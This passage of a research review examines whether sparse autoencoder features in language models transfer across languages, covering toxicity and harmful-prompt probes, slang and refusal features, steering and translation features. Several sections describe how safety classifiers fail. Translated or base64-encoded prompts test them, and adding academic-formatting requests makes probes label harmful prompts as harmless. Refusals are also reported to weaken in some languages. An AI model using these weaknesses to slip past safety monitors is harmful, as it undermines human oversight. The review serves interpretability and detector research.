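|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlors | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Locations, particularly indoor spaces | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Locations within a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Travel and tourism | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| Numbers, dates and measurements | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Computer systems and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Laboratory equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |

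Some of these features look like coincidences. Living rooms have little to do with computers, yet the computer systems feature scored 0.92 in English, then fell below chance in French. But dropping the seven less relevant features and keeping only the first raised the French AUC by 0.024, from about 0.62 to 0.64. The loss from English to French was about 0.38, so irrelevant features explain only a small part of it.

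Pruning also helped slightly in one of two other tasks, raising the AUC by 0.052, but failed in the other. The researchers conclude that the main problem is that the features themselves don't respond to the same content after the change.

The labels poorly predicted which features would work in French. The feature for laboratory equipment, which o1 ranked last, scored about as well as the one for living rooms. Labels can mislead in English too. The best single feature for recognising places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so searching the labels for "Italy" would not have found it.

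### Anthropic's classifier for translated prompts

An earlier result looks much more favourable to features. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes to separate harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. One test set contained prompts translated into other languages, such as Korean and Hebrew, or converted into encodings such as base64, which rewrites text as letters, digits and symbols. The probe on SAE features had an AUC of 0.96, meaning that it ranked the harmful prompt above the harmless one in 96% of pairs. The probe on raw activations had an AUC of 0.90. The gap between the two probes was wider than on the original prompts.

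The team describes the work as preliminary, like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. It also says raw activations are a strong baseline and may be preferable when performance matters most. Raw activations did slightly better than features on prompts written by people.

The test set has one score for translations and encodings together, so it doesn't show how well features transfer between languages. The features' whole advantage could come from base64-encoded text. The post's only example is an English question about pneumonia in text-message spelling, which the raw probe classified differently from the same question in normal spelling.

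A high score on translated prompts can also come from features unrelated to weapons. Bricken and colleagues found that one important feature fired on requests for academic formatting, such as a word count or italics. In the training data, such requests mostly came with harmless prompts, so the classifier treated them as a sign of harmlessness. The feature was active on 10 to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic datasets, including the translated one, and removing it lowered the scores there. A request for 2,000 words stays the same in translation, so a formatting feature can work well in other languages and still be a bad basis for a detector. When the team added similar requests to harmful prompts, both kinds of probe classified almost all of those prompts as harmless.

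### Pooling and the choice of baseline

Part of the disagreement between the two studies may come from how they combine tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues read features only at the last token, while Bricken and colleagues took each feature's highest value over the whole prompt (max pooling), which gives a probe about 100 times as many active features.

Kantamneni and colleagues argue that this made the baseline too weak. By their account, the Anthropic team also took the highest value of each raw coordinate. A single coordinate usually has no meaning of its own, so its maximum tells a probe little. They replaced this baseline with attention pooling:

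score = Σₜ softmaxₜ(xₜ · q) (xₜ · v)

Here xₜ is the activation vector at token t. The probe learns a vector q, which determines how much each token counts, and a vector v, which scores the token's content.

They compared the methods on 60 of their datasets. Max-pooled feature probes beat the last-token baseline on 19.6% of them, compared with 2.2% for last-token feature probes. When the baselines could use attention pooling, feature probes won on only 8.7%. The critics could not access Anthropic's translated prompts, and nobody has repeated the comparison on them, so it casts doubt on the gap between 0.96 and 0.90 but doesn't show that the gap would disappear. Subhash and Josh add that the Anthropic result comes from a single dataset and has no error margins.

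The "living room" feature stays at zero on the French phrase itself, so better pooling, which finds features that fire earlier in a sentence, would not have made it work in French.

### English-trained detectors for toxic text

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise toxic text, such as insults, from the features of Gemma-2-9B, and reported separate scores for each language. For each text, they summed each feature's strength over all tokens and recorded a 1 if the total was above 1 and a 0 otherwise. They then fitted a logistic regression on all the features, 16,000 or 131,000 depending on the dictionary.

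The scores are F1 values, which combine the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags. On a balanced test set, flipping a coin gives about 0.5. The overlap column compares the 20 most important features of the English classifier with those of a classifier trained on the other language.

| Test language | F1, trained on English | F1, trained on the test language | Overlap of top 20 (Jaccard) | Shared features out of 20 |
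|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.888 | 0.973 | 0.237 | about 8 |
| Spanish | 0.768 | 0.926 | 0.212 | about 7 |
| German | 0.710 | 0.945 | 0.098 | about 4 |
| Chinese | 0.592 | 0.856 | 0.061 | about 2 |

The English-trained classifier works well in Russian, fairly well in Spanish and German, and barely better than chance in Chinese. It scores lower than a classifier trained on the language itself, by between 0.085 (Russian) and 0.264 (Chinese). The chat version of the model scores slightly higher, and the languages rank in the same order.

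Language may not be the only reason for these losses. When the researchers translated the texts into English first, the scores hardly changed. Chinese, for example, went from 0.592 to 0.593. If the only problem were that the features failed to fire on Chinese, translation should have raised the score. Translation may have softened the insults. The datasets are also not parallel text, so the Chinese data may count different things as toxic.

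The paper also reports that features outperform raw activations, but in this multilingual task the difference was tiny at layer 20 of the base model, where the average F1 was 0.794 for features and 0.792 for raw activations. At layer 9, raw activations scored 0.013 higher. The objection about pooling applies here too, because the feature classifiers used all tokens and the baseline used only the last one.

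### Why a group can work where one feature fails

A classifier that uses many features can still work in another language if only some of them carry over. Suppose three features each add 2 to the score of a toxic sentence, and the classifier flags anything above 3. If one of them doesn't fire on the Russian version, the score is still 4 and the classifier flags the sentence. A detector that used only the missing feature would miss it. This would explain how a classifier can do well in Russian even though only about 8 of the top 20 features are the same. It would also explain why performance falls as the overlap shrinks from Russian to Chinese, though four languages are too few to establish a trend.

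An OR-rule, which flags a sentence if any of several features fires, can in theory miss far fewer sentences than a single feature. If three features each miss 30% of Serbian sentences, about the rate Karne found at layer 53, and their misses are independent, the rule misses only 2.7%. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because a rare script or an unusual spelling can affect all three features at once. The rule also produces more false alarms. If three features each fire on 5% of unrelated sentences, and these errors are independent, the rule flags about 14% of those sentences.

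Adding features to a detector doesn't help if the extra ones carry over no better. The "living room" probe did slightly worse with eight features than with one. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, found a similar limit within English. They used one set of questions about short passages to find features in Gemma 2 that detect whether a question is answerable, then tested those features on four other sets. Combining features improved accuracy on the original questions, but on the other sets the combinations did no better than the best single feature. Good features existed for some of the other sets, but the search on the original questions had missed them.

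The search data may matter more than the number of features. English examples can't separate shared features from English-only ones, but adding even a few examples in other languages would favour the shared ones. Nobody has tested the substitution account directly. A direct test would require removing features from a working classifier one at a time and comparing how much performance drops in each language.

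### Tests on newer models

A test from May 2026 gives features less room to compensate for one another. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, used up to ten features as a toxicity detector in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, with an OR-rule and no learned weights. For each feature, they calculated

Δ = P(fires | toxic) − P(fires | clean)

and kept those with the highest values. A feature counted as firing if it was active anywhere in the text. In English, the best detectors had an F1 above 0.90, and using more than a few features added little.

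The team then ran the English-chosen features on 12 other languages. They transferred well to Russian and French, less well to Arabic and Chinese, and worst to Amharic. The larger model did better and varied less between languages. The reported scores use the best layer for each test language, so a user who chose the layer using only English data might get somewhat lower scores.

A shortage of Chinese training text is unlikely to explain the weak result in Chinese, because Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba and have presumably seen a great deal of Chinese. The toxic texts come from the same collection that Gallifant and colleagues used, where even the classifier trained on Chinese had the lowest score of its kind. Differences between the datasets may again explain part of the result, as may the distance between Chinese and English.

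*Qwen-Scope* does not include a comparison with raw activations, but two other papers show that probes trained on raw activations can transfer across languages. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-4B to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. A probe trained only on English had an average AUC of 0.729 in nine other languages, compared with 0.758 for probes trained on each language. Spreading the same amount of training data over ten languages raised the average to 0.741. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that English-trained probes for grammatical sentences also worked to some extent in six other languages, including Japanese and Chinese. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well. These tasks differ too much from toxicity detection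 to compare scores directly, but given these results, any multilingual feature detector should have to beat a baseline that uses raw activations.

### Choosing features in the target language

Developers who have some text in the target language can avoid relying on English. *Qwen-Scope* found that features chosen using a tenth of the original examples, or about 400 per language, kept about 99% of the detectors' average performance.

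Developers can also train the SAE itself on the target language. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for names, addresses and other personal information in English and Japanese messages to Rakuten, a Japanese company. Goodfire trained an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B on both languages, then trained probes on artificial messages. Feature probes beat raw-activation probes on Japanese and mixed text, but not on English alone. The Japanese comparison used a different version of the model and a different SAE, so language may not be the only reason for the difference. On real messages in both languages, the feature probes found more of the personal information than raw-activation or attention probes did, and Rakuten put them into use.

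## Features whose meaning changes with the language

A feature that fires often in another language may still respond to different content there, and miss rates don't measure this. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of features involved in translation, notes that relatively little work tests whether interpretability findings keep their meaning across languages. The clearest evidence so far comes from slang, though the most dramatic claim is about refusals.

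### Four kinds of change

Suppose a feature's English label is "slang" and it fits English text well. In another language, the feature could differ in four ways:

| Change | What the feature does in the other language | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| It covers less | Fires on only some of the slang | Several measured examples |
| It covers more | Fires on slang and on much other text | A few features, with other possible explanations |
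| It responds to something unrelated | Fires on cooking terms, for example | Mixed meanings within English, but no firm case across languages |
| It points the opposite way | Fires on formal text | One disputed feature |

Measuring how often the feature fires on slang and how often it fires on other text distinguishes most of these cases. The feature covers less if the first rate falls, and more if only the second rises. The share of its firings that are on slang is a worse measure, because it also depends on how common slang is. If a feature fires on 50% of slang and 5% of other text, 91% of its firings are on slang when half the text is slang, but only 34% are when a twentieth of it is.

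A feature can reverse its meaning in another language only if its label describes something that has an opposite. A feature's strength is never below zero, so reversing would mean firing on that opposite. For example, a slang feature could fire on formal language, and a feature for refusing requests could fire on complying with them, but a volcano feature has no opposite to fire on.

### A refusal feature that reverses in Japanese

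The claim of a reversal comes from a short study posted on an online forum. Its author gave harmful requests to Gemma-2-2B-IT, the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, in English and in machine translations into Dutch, Spanish and Japanese. GPT-4o-mini read the first 30 tokens of each answer and judged whether the model had refused. For each feature and language, the author then tested whether refusals were more common when the feature was stronger, and fitted a logistic regression with that feature as the only input.

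Feature 14018 had a coefficient for refusal of +0.98 in English (p = 0.014) and −0.79 in Japanese. The author had standardised the feature strengths, so an increase of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of a refusal by about 2.7 in English and cut them by more than half in Japanese. Most of the other features that predicted refusal in English had weaker effects in the other three languages, and some also changed sign. The author concludes that refusal features do not keep their meaning across languages.

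The weaker effects are poor evidence for this conclusion, because the author chose the features for their significance in English. A feature can pass a significance test partly by luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to other languages. Suppose many features have a true coefficient of 0.4 in every language, and the estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.4. If estimates above about 0.66 are significant, 26% of the features pass in English, and their English estimates average 0.90. In any other language, the estimates for these same features average 0.40, about three quarters of them are not significant, and 16% are negative, even though the features' meaning hasn't changed.

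Some of the features may have no connection with refusal even in English. The dictionary has about 16,000 features, and at a cut-off of p = 0.05, one unrelated feature in 20 passes by chance. If 1,000 features fired often enough to test, about 50 would pass by chance, and the study found dozens. The plot also leaves out every non-English result that stayed significant, so it would show a loss of meaning even if most features kept their meaning.

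Selection doesn't explain feature 14018 as easily. Its p-value in Japanese was 0.999 in a test of whether higher strength goes with more refusals. A test in the opposite direction would have given about 0.001, so the negative association in Japanese is statistically stronger than the positive one in English. But with 50 features in three languages, the chance of finding at least one reversal this strong by luck would be roughly one in seven, assuming the tests are independent.

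The reversal could also come from how the study counted refusals. A commenter suggests that many Japanese refusals begin with a polite preamble, so the model may not refuse within 30 tokens. Missing some refusals at random would only move the coefficient towards zero. It would reverse only if the judge missed mainly the refusals on which the feature was strong. That could happen if the feature responds to requests that get especially long apologies, though nobody has checked.

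Nobody checked the translations either, and the author counted useless answers as non-refusals, including any nonsense the small model produced because it misunderstood a Japanese request. The commenter proposes a more direct test: collecting typical refusal phrases in each language and checking whether the feature makes them more likely in English and less likely in Japanese.

It is unclear which feature this is, because the post places it in the final layer in one passage and in layer 12, about halfway through the model, in another. Each layer has its own dictionary, so the features numbered 14018 in the two layers are unrelated. The study also doesn't use the feature's label, and calls 14018 a refusal feature only because of the correlation in English.

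### A refusal can disappear without a change of meaning

A feature labeled "refusal" may represent something in the request that usually leads the model to refuse, rather than the refusal itself. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found that models' internal activity still distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in languages where the models refuse much less often. A feature for harmful content could therefore keep its meaning in Japanese while its connection with refusal weakens.

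*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) also found a loss of effect rather than a reversal. Refusal directions taken from languages where the model's safety training works at least partly also worked in other languages, but those taken from languages where it works badly had little effect in any language. For now, the forum study is a reason to test refusal features in each language, but it doesn't establish that any of them reverses.

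### Slang in three languages

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, give much better evidence about how features differ between languages. They used English, Hebrew and Russian text to search Gemma-2-9B-IT for features that respond to slang.

Their method depends on words with both a literal and a slang sense. "Fire" is literal in a sentence about a big fire in London and slang in "That movie was straight fire". Native speakers listed 130 such words in English, 18 in Hebrew and 15 in Russian, and the researchers collected 8,621 uses from subtitles, forums, song lyrics, social media and similar sources. GPT-4o-mini classified the unlabeled uses as slang or literal. In hand-checked samples, at least 92% of the uses it classified as slang were slang.

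The researchers measured feature activations on the tokens of the word itself, at layers 9 and 20 of the model's 42 layers, using dictionaries of 131,072 features. They scored each feature in each language by how much more often it fired on slang uses of the word than on literal ones. *Qwen-Scope* used the same kind of difference for toxicity.

A feature that responds only to the word "fire", whatever its meaning, activates equally often on both senses and scores zero. A feature can score high only if its activation depends on the context.

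They then took the 100 features with the highest scores in each language and compared the lists:

| | Layer 9 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| On all three lists | 9 | 10 |
| On exactly two lists | 32 | 30 |
| On one list only | 209 | 210 |

Only about 4% of the 250 features at each layer are on all three lists, but this is far more than chance would produce. The researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels within each language 10,000 times and made new lists each time. All three new lists shared 0.74 features on average, and never more than seven. This test is stricter than a comparison with three random lists of 100 features from the whole dictionary, which would almost never share a feature. Shuffling the labels does not change each feature's overall firing rate, so features that fire often on these words can still appear on several lists by chance.

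The 210 features on only one list are harder to interpret. A feature on only the English list could have just missed the Hebrew list at number 101, so its absence there doesn't mean that it fires only in English or means something else in Hebrew. The words also differ between languages. Five words account for 78.5% of the slang uses in Hebrew but only 22.6% in English, so some of the Hebrew features may be specific to those five words. Splitting the English words into two groups and making a list from each would show how much two lists differ within one language. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the difference between the English and Hebrew lists is due to language.

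Lists of features for harmful content also differ between languages. *Qwen-Scope* listed the ten best toxicity features for each of 13 languages. The lists overlapped most between related languages, especially European ones, and in the middle layers. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, ranked features by how well they predicted harmful or safe replies in three models and eight languages. In the late layers, the English features had the least in common with those of other languages. However, Upadhyaya and Sikdar kept only the top five features per language, so a feature ranked fifth in one language and sixth in another counted as absent from the second.

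### What happens to individual slang features

The firing rates of single features are more informative than the lists, and Kialy and colleagues publish these rates for the highest-scoring features. Each cell in this table gives the percentage of slang tokens on which the feature fires, followed by the percentage of literal tokens.

| Feature | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35440 (layer 20) | 59.9 / 7.8 | 24.0 / 2.8 | 28.8 / 1.3 |
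| 93521 (layer 20) | 40.7 / 1.0 | 13.4 / 0.3 | 43.0 / 1.0 |
| 58884 (layer 9) | 38.7 / 2.0 | 29.2 / 10.6 | 52.8 / 11.7 |
| 115163 (layer 20) | difference of zero | 51.7 / 29.6 | 46.8 / 8.9 |

Feature 35440 looks like a clear case of a feature that covers less of a concept outside English. It fires on 60% of slang tokens in English but on less than 30% in the other two languages, and it rarely fires on literal uses in any of the three. A "slang" label would be right for most of the Hebrew words on which the feature fires, but the feature doesn't fire on most Hebrew slang.

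However, tokenization may explain part of this gap. The English slang words are nearly all single tokens, while the Hebrew and Russian ones average almost two, and each token counts separately. If the feature fires on only one token per word, it responds to about 46% of the slang words in Hebrew and 55% in Russian, which is close to the English rate. Counting words instead of tokens would show whether this is the case. Even without this correction, feature 93521 fires slightly more often on slang in Russian than in English.

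Feature 58884 is the best example of a feature that fires more broadly in Hebrew and Russian than in English. It fires on 2% of literal tokens in English, 10.6% in Hebrew and 11.7% in Russian. In a sample with equal numbers of slang and literal tokens, 95% of its firings would be on slang in English, 82% in Russian and 73% in Hebrew. This doesn't prove that its meaning is broader in Hebrew and Russian, because the difference could come from the texts. The Russian sentences come from social media, and many of the Hebrew ones come from forums, plays and lyrics. If the feature responds to the casual tone of a whole sentence, it would also fire on literal words in casual sentences.

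Feature 115163 distinguishes slang from literal uses in Hebrew and Russian, but not at all in English. Yet the words it promotes most in the model's output include "stuff", "crazy" and "gonna", so someone who labelled it from these words would probably call it a feature for informal English, even though it doesn't help to detect English slang. This can mean that the feature hardly fires on either the slang or the literal uses in English, and so covers less in that language, or that it fires equally often on both, and so responds to something other than slang there.

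Narrower coverage has the most support. The "living room" feature that did not fire on the French phrase is another example. Many of the Serbian misses that Karne counted are also examples, although the hand check did not establish how many of those sentences contain the labelled concept.

### Changing formality with the shared features

Kialy and colleagues also tested whether the ten shared features at layer 20 affect what the model writes. They averaged the features' decoder rows, scaled the result to a length of one, and called this direction v. While the model generated text, they changed its activation vector h at every new token:

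h′ = h + αv

A positive α should make the text more casual and a negative one more formal. The model completed 20 openings, such as "The coffee from that shop tastes", in nine languages at six values of α from −150 to 100. GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1. Six of the nine languages had not been used to choose the features.

| Language | Used to choose the features? | Correlation between α and formality |
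|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | −0.506 |
| Hebrew | Yes | −0.398 |
| Russian | Yes | −0.505 |
| German | No | −0.458 |
| Japanese | No | −0.508 |
| Hindi | No | −0.425 |
| Thai | No | −0.499 |
| Georgian | No | −0.328 |
| Amharic | No | −0.437 |

The features work about as well in the six new languages as in the original three. Average formality across the six fell from 0.548 at the most formal setting to 0.245 at the most casual, with most of the change at the casual end. The correlations are moderate, partly because the completions also vary for other reasons. If the relationship is roughly linear, α accounts for 11% of the variation in formality in Georgian and 26% in Japanese.

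The casual completions included slang that wasn't translated from English. For the opening "In my opinion, the movie was", the English version continued with "so good", while the Russian one used a slang word that literally means "bomb".

Random features did not have this effect. In English, moving α from −150 to 150 lowered formality from 0.615 to 0.165 with the shared features, but left it at about 0.43 with sets of ten random ones. The results in German were similar. The researchers didn't run this control in the other seven languages.

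The ratings are less reliable in some languages than in others. GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.80 in German and 0.77 in English, but only 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. Nobody checked them against human ratings in Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian or Amharic. About 10% of all completions switched to another language, usually English and mostly at the casual settings. A casual English answer to a Georgian prompt would still count as a success.

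A further experiment shows that the lists of top features can mislead, because a feature missing from a language's list can still affect formality in that language. The researchers steered each of the three original languages using features that were among the 20 best in both of the other two, but not in that language itself. At layer 20, the correlations were between −0.72 and −0.77. These are not directly comparable with those in the table, because a correlation also depends on the values of α. For example, the shared features reach −0.79 in English when α takes only the values −150, 0 and 150.

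The experiment shows that the same direction makes text more casual in many languages, but not that the features detect slang in all of them. Adding v changes the activation vector whether or not the features fire, so v could affect Georgian output even if the features never fire on Georgian slang.

### One spelling with two meanings

A feature could respond to something unrelated in another language if it follows the spelling of words more than their meaning. This already happens within English. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested SAEs for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on words with several senses. Depending on the layer, 18 to 32% of the active features did not distinguish between the senses. One is labelled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", yet it fires about equally strongly on different senses of 232 words, including "church", "kick" and "cell".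 The study concludes that this feature encodes word form, but it fires on 47.5% of all inputs, so it can't be following any particular word.

*MetaSAEs* (2026) describes one feature that fires on both baked cookies and browser cookies, and another that fires on both sudden moments and the Flash software. A second SAE, trained with a different method, separated these senses into different features, so the mixing came at least partly from the first SAE.

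A feature that fires on both senses of "cookie" could seem to change meaning in another language. German speakers usually call the baked kind "Kekse" and the browser kind "Cookies". If the feature follows the spelling, then in German it would fire mostly on text about websites, and a label such as "baked goods" would be wrong there even though the feature works the same way in both languages.

Features can also fire in two languages without having a clear meaning in either. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on six training checkpoints of an English-Japanese model. They collected up to 50 top examples per feature and called a feature mixed if neither language made up at least 90% of them. Early in training, most features were mixed, but they fired on what looked like random fragments. One responded to parts of an English earl's name, the word "pollution" and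 a Japanese phrase about a noblewoman. Later, more features specialised in one language. By the end, the share of mixed features had risen again, but these now fired on matching content in both languages, such as definitions of terms.

This is reassuring about finished models, but the evidence is limited. The researchers judged the meaning of only 100 features per snapshot and looked at the top examples from both languages together. A feature whose strongest examples match could still respond to something else in weaker Japanese examples.

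### What would demonstrate a change of meaning

The most direct test would be to collect a feature's strongest examples separately in each language. A pooled sample can hide a second meaning, because one language may supply all the strongest examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the different meanings of neuron 221 only because they kept their four text sources apart. In their data, the ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between two sources. A feature's strongest Serbian examples may likewise be much weaker than its English ones, so researchers should also compare passages of similar strength. Otherwise they could mistake a difference between strong and weak activations for a difference between languages.

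The people or models writing the labels shouldn't know which language the passages come from or the feature's existing label. In the BERT study, the annotators knew which source each set of sentences came from. Translating all passages into one language before labelling would hide their origin, but it would also remove patterns in spelling and grammar, so it works best for topic labels.

Scoring each label on both languages can then distinguish a change in meaning from a poor label. If the meaning has changed, the English label should predict the feature's firing well in English and badly in Serbian, and the Serbian label should do the reverse. If the Serbian label works in both languages, the English label was simply poor.

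The test also needs a baseline within one language. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that patterns can differ even between English sources, so a label derived from English news may also fail on English novels. The results would point to language as the cause only if English and Serbian news differed more than two samples of English news did.

An intervention would show whether the difference affects the model's output. If a feature represents casual language in English and formal language in Japanese, ablating it should make English text more formal and Japanese text more casual. Researchers should select the features on one set of examples and measure them on another, so that chance in the selection isn't mistaken for a loss of meaning. Neither the refusal study nor the slang study meets all these conditions. The slang study has an intervention and a good control for vocabulary, but it compares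 different words in different kinds of text and doesn't label features separately for each language.

*Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) provides material for one such test. It includes 511 false friends, words with the same spelling but different meanings in Dutch and English, and 2,806 words that share both spelling and meaning. The false friend "met", for example, is the past tense of "meet" in English and means "with" in Dutch. If a feature for meetings fires on the Dutch word, it is responding to the spelling. The words with a shared meaning would serve as a control, because a feature that responds to meaning should fire on them in both languages. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (2025) provides similar words for English paired with Spanish, French and German, with sentences that make their meaning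 clear.

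## Whether a feature has the same effect on output in every language

A feature can fire on the same content in two languages and still affect the model's output differently in each. To test this, researchers steer the model by changing the feature's strength as it runs, then compare the results across languages. Steering with slang features made text more casual in nine languages, but the researchers had picked those features because they responded to slang. Another team picked features only because they kept firing during translation, and one in 22 had the expected effect. Features picked for a grammatical concept, such as plural or past tense, did better.

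### Firing and effect are separate

An SAE's encoder determines when a feature fires, and its decoder row determines what the feature adds to the activation vector, so a feature can respond to a clear pattern and still have little effect on the next word. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, sampled 100 features per layer in two Gemma 2 models. They measured how well each feature's decoder row matched the tokens that activate it, and how much more the model produced the tokens that the row promotes when they strengthened the feature. Few features scored high on both measures. A layer 8 feature fires on the word "primary", but strengthening it moderately had no useful effect, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school" as if it had just read "primary". A layer 22 feature for hair scored zero on the first measure, yet strengthening it made the model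 mention hair in otherwise fluent sentences.

A feature's decoder row is the same in every language, but the rest of the activation vector isn't, and later layers respond to the sum. In an article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The features that produce the answer "large" work in several languages, but they often promote the English word more strongly than its equivalents in other languages. Another feature promotes the word for "large" in Romance languages such as French and suppresses it in others, especially English.

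Ablation and amplification both multiply a feature's strength zᵢ by a factor α. If dᵢ is the feature's decoder row, the activation vector h becomes

h′ = h + (α − 1)zᵢdᵢ

Setting α to 0 ablates the feature, and setting it to 2 doubles its activation, zᵢ. If the feature isn't firing, zᵢ is zero and scaling it changes nothing, so this test, unlike the slang experiment, measures firing and effect together.

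If a feature has the same function in two languages, multiplying it by the same factor should change the output in the same direction and by a similar amount. But a feature can also mainly affect one language. In *LangFIR* (2026), removing the two features most specific to a language from Llama 3.1 8B made the model worse at predicting text in that language and hardly affected other languages. Removing the two English features, however, changed almost nothing. The proposed explanation is that information specific to English is spread across many features, so removing two has little effect.

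### Searching for a translation switch

Chat models asked to translate a text sometimes answer it, summarise it or give advice about it instead. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Translation Switch*, used English prompts and English source sentences to search Gemma-2-2B-IT for features that start a translation. They narrowed 1,004 frequently active features to 45. Doubling one found on English-to-Chinese examples reduced failed outputs from 19% to 10% in Chinese and from 42% to 29% in Arabic.

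Nguyen and colleagues extended this search to other languages in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*. They used 98 example sentences with their translations and recorded which features fired at three positions: just before the source text, at the end of the target language's name and at the end of the translation. They kept the 50 strongest features at each position, counting only those that fired in more than 60% of cases with an average strength above 10.

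In a second step, they ablated each of these features and measured how the model's activity changed at the last token. A feature passed if at least 95% of the variation in these changes lay along a single direction. They ran both steps separately in four settings, which remove English by degrees:

| Translation | Language of the prompt | Features found, Gemma 2 | Features found, Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
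| English to Chinese | English | 42 | 45 |
| Chinese to English | Chinese | 53 | 104 |
| Chinese to Japanese | English | 59 | 65 |
| Chinese to Japanese | Chinese | 83 | 206 |
| Found in all four settings | | 22 | 22 |

The models are Gemma-2-2B-IT and Gemma-3-4B-IT, with about 16,000 features per layer. It is a coincidence that both ended with 22. (The paper gives a limit of 150 candidates per setting, which the figure of 206 exceeds, so the limit must have worked differently from the description.)

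In Gemma 2, just over half of the 42 features from the English-prompt setting recur in all four settings. This overlap suggests, but does not establish, that the model translates in much the same way whatever the language.

Neither filter requires a feature to matter for translation. A feature can fire on nearly every translation prompt because the prompts all contain an instruction or a colon. The second filter checks only the direction of a change, not its size. At the feature's own layer, ablation always subtracts some multiple of the same decoder row, so the direction there can't vary.

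### How to read the COMET scores

In the third step, the researchers ablated or doubled each of the 22 features at the last token of the prompt and compared the resulting translations of 862 other examples with the model's normal ones. They scored the translations with COMET, a model trained on human ratings of translation quality. COMET takes the source sentence, the translation and a reference translation, and gives a score from 0 to 1, usually multiplied by 100.

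*Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) compared COMET scores with human judgements of thousands of translation systems. When two systems differed by 0.56 points, people preferred the higher-scoring one about 80% of the time. They preferred it 90% of the time when the difference was 0.94 points, and 95% when it was 1.53.

Those were ordinary translation systems, whereas a chat model sometimes fails to translate at all. COMET doesn't score such failures as zero. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that in English-to-Chinese tests, a real system scored 86, the same content in Russian scored 66, and an empty output scored 39. A small change in the average score can therefore come from a larger change in how often the model translates.

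### One feature works as a switch

A feature that starts translation should improve the average score when doubled and lower it when ablated. In Gemma 2, only feature 5717 at layer 10 did both in all four settings. In Gemma 3, feature 2456 at layer 20 did so most strongly. The table shows the change in COMET points:

| Setting | Gemma 2, doubled | Gemma 2, ablated | Gemma 3, doubled | Gemma 3, ablated |
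|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese, English prompt | +4.61 | −5.85 | +1.40 | −3.29 |
| Chinese to English, Chinese prompt | +2.33 | −0.49 | +1.45 | −3.49 |
| Chinese to Japanese, English prompt | +3.66 | −4.79 | +0.59 | −4.15 |
| Chinese to Japanese, Chinese prompt | +5.22 | −3.96 | +2.23 | −3.78 |

The Gemma 2 feature seems to affect whether the model translates at all more than the quality of its translations. For one news report, ablating the feature turned a Chinese translation into an English summary that began "The text you provided describes". The researchers also ran a language identifier on the outputs. In the first setting, doubling the feature reduced the share of outputs that were not in Chinese by 13.7 percentage points, and ablating it raised the share by 17.3. If the whole change in COMET came from outputs that switched into or out of Chinese, each gained or lost about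 34 points under either intervention. That is between the score drops for wrong-language and empty outputs in Zouhar and colleagues' test.

The search across languages doesn't seem to have missed a better feature. The researchers also doubled the 20 Gemma 2 features they had found only with the English prompt or in some of the settings, and none raised COMET by more than 0.65 points. But neither of the two features that Wu and colleagues highlight is among the 42. A difference in numbering may explain this. Wu and colleagues say in one place that their SAEs were trained on the MLP components and in another that they were trained on the activation vectors between layers, and the same number refers to a different feature in each kind of SAE.

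### The same feature in 23 settings

The researchers then tested the two switch features in 23 combinations of source, target and prompt language, adding Arabic, Russian and Vietnamese. In all 23, doubling feature 5717 in Gemma 2 raised COMET by 1.00 to 7.46 points, and ablating it lowered COMET by 0.49 to 8.93 points.

Doubling Gemma 3's feature improved the score in 22 of 23 settings, 19 significantly, and ablating it lowered the score in the same 22. In the remaining setting, Arabic to English with an Arabic prompt, neither intervention had a significant effect. The gains from doubling are also less certain in Gemma 3. On chrF++, a score based on overlapping characters and words, doubling lowered the result in 10 of the 23 settings, while ablation still lowered it in 22.

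The direction of the effect is therefore nearly constant, but its size varies a lot. The clearest comparison is English-to-Chinese translation in Gemma 2, where the team changed only the language of the prompt:

| Language of the prompt | Normal COMET score | Doubled | Ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63.33 | +4.61 | −5.85 |
| Chinese | 68.61 | +3.70 | −5.09 |
| Vietnamese | 65.00 | +3.61 | −4.66 |
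| Russian | 68.60 | +1.67 | −2.78 |
| Japanese | 57.67 | +1.57 | −2.60 |

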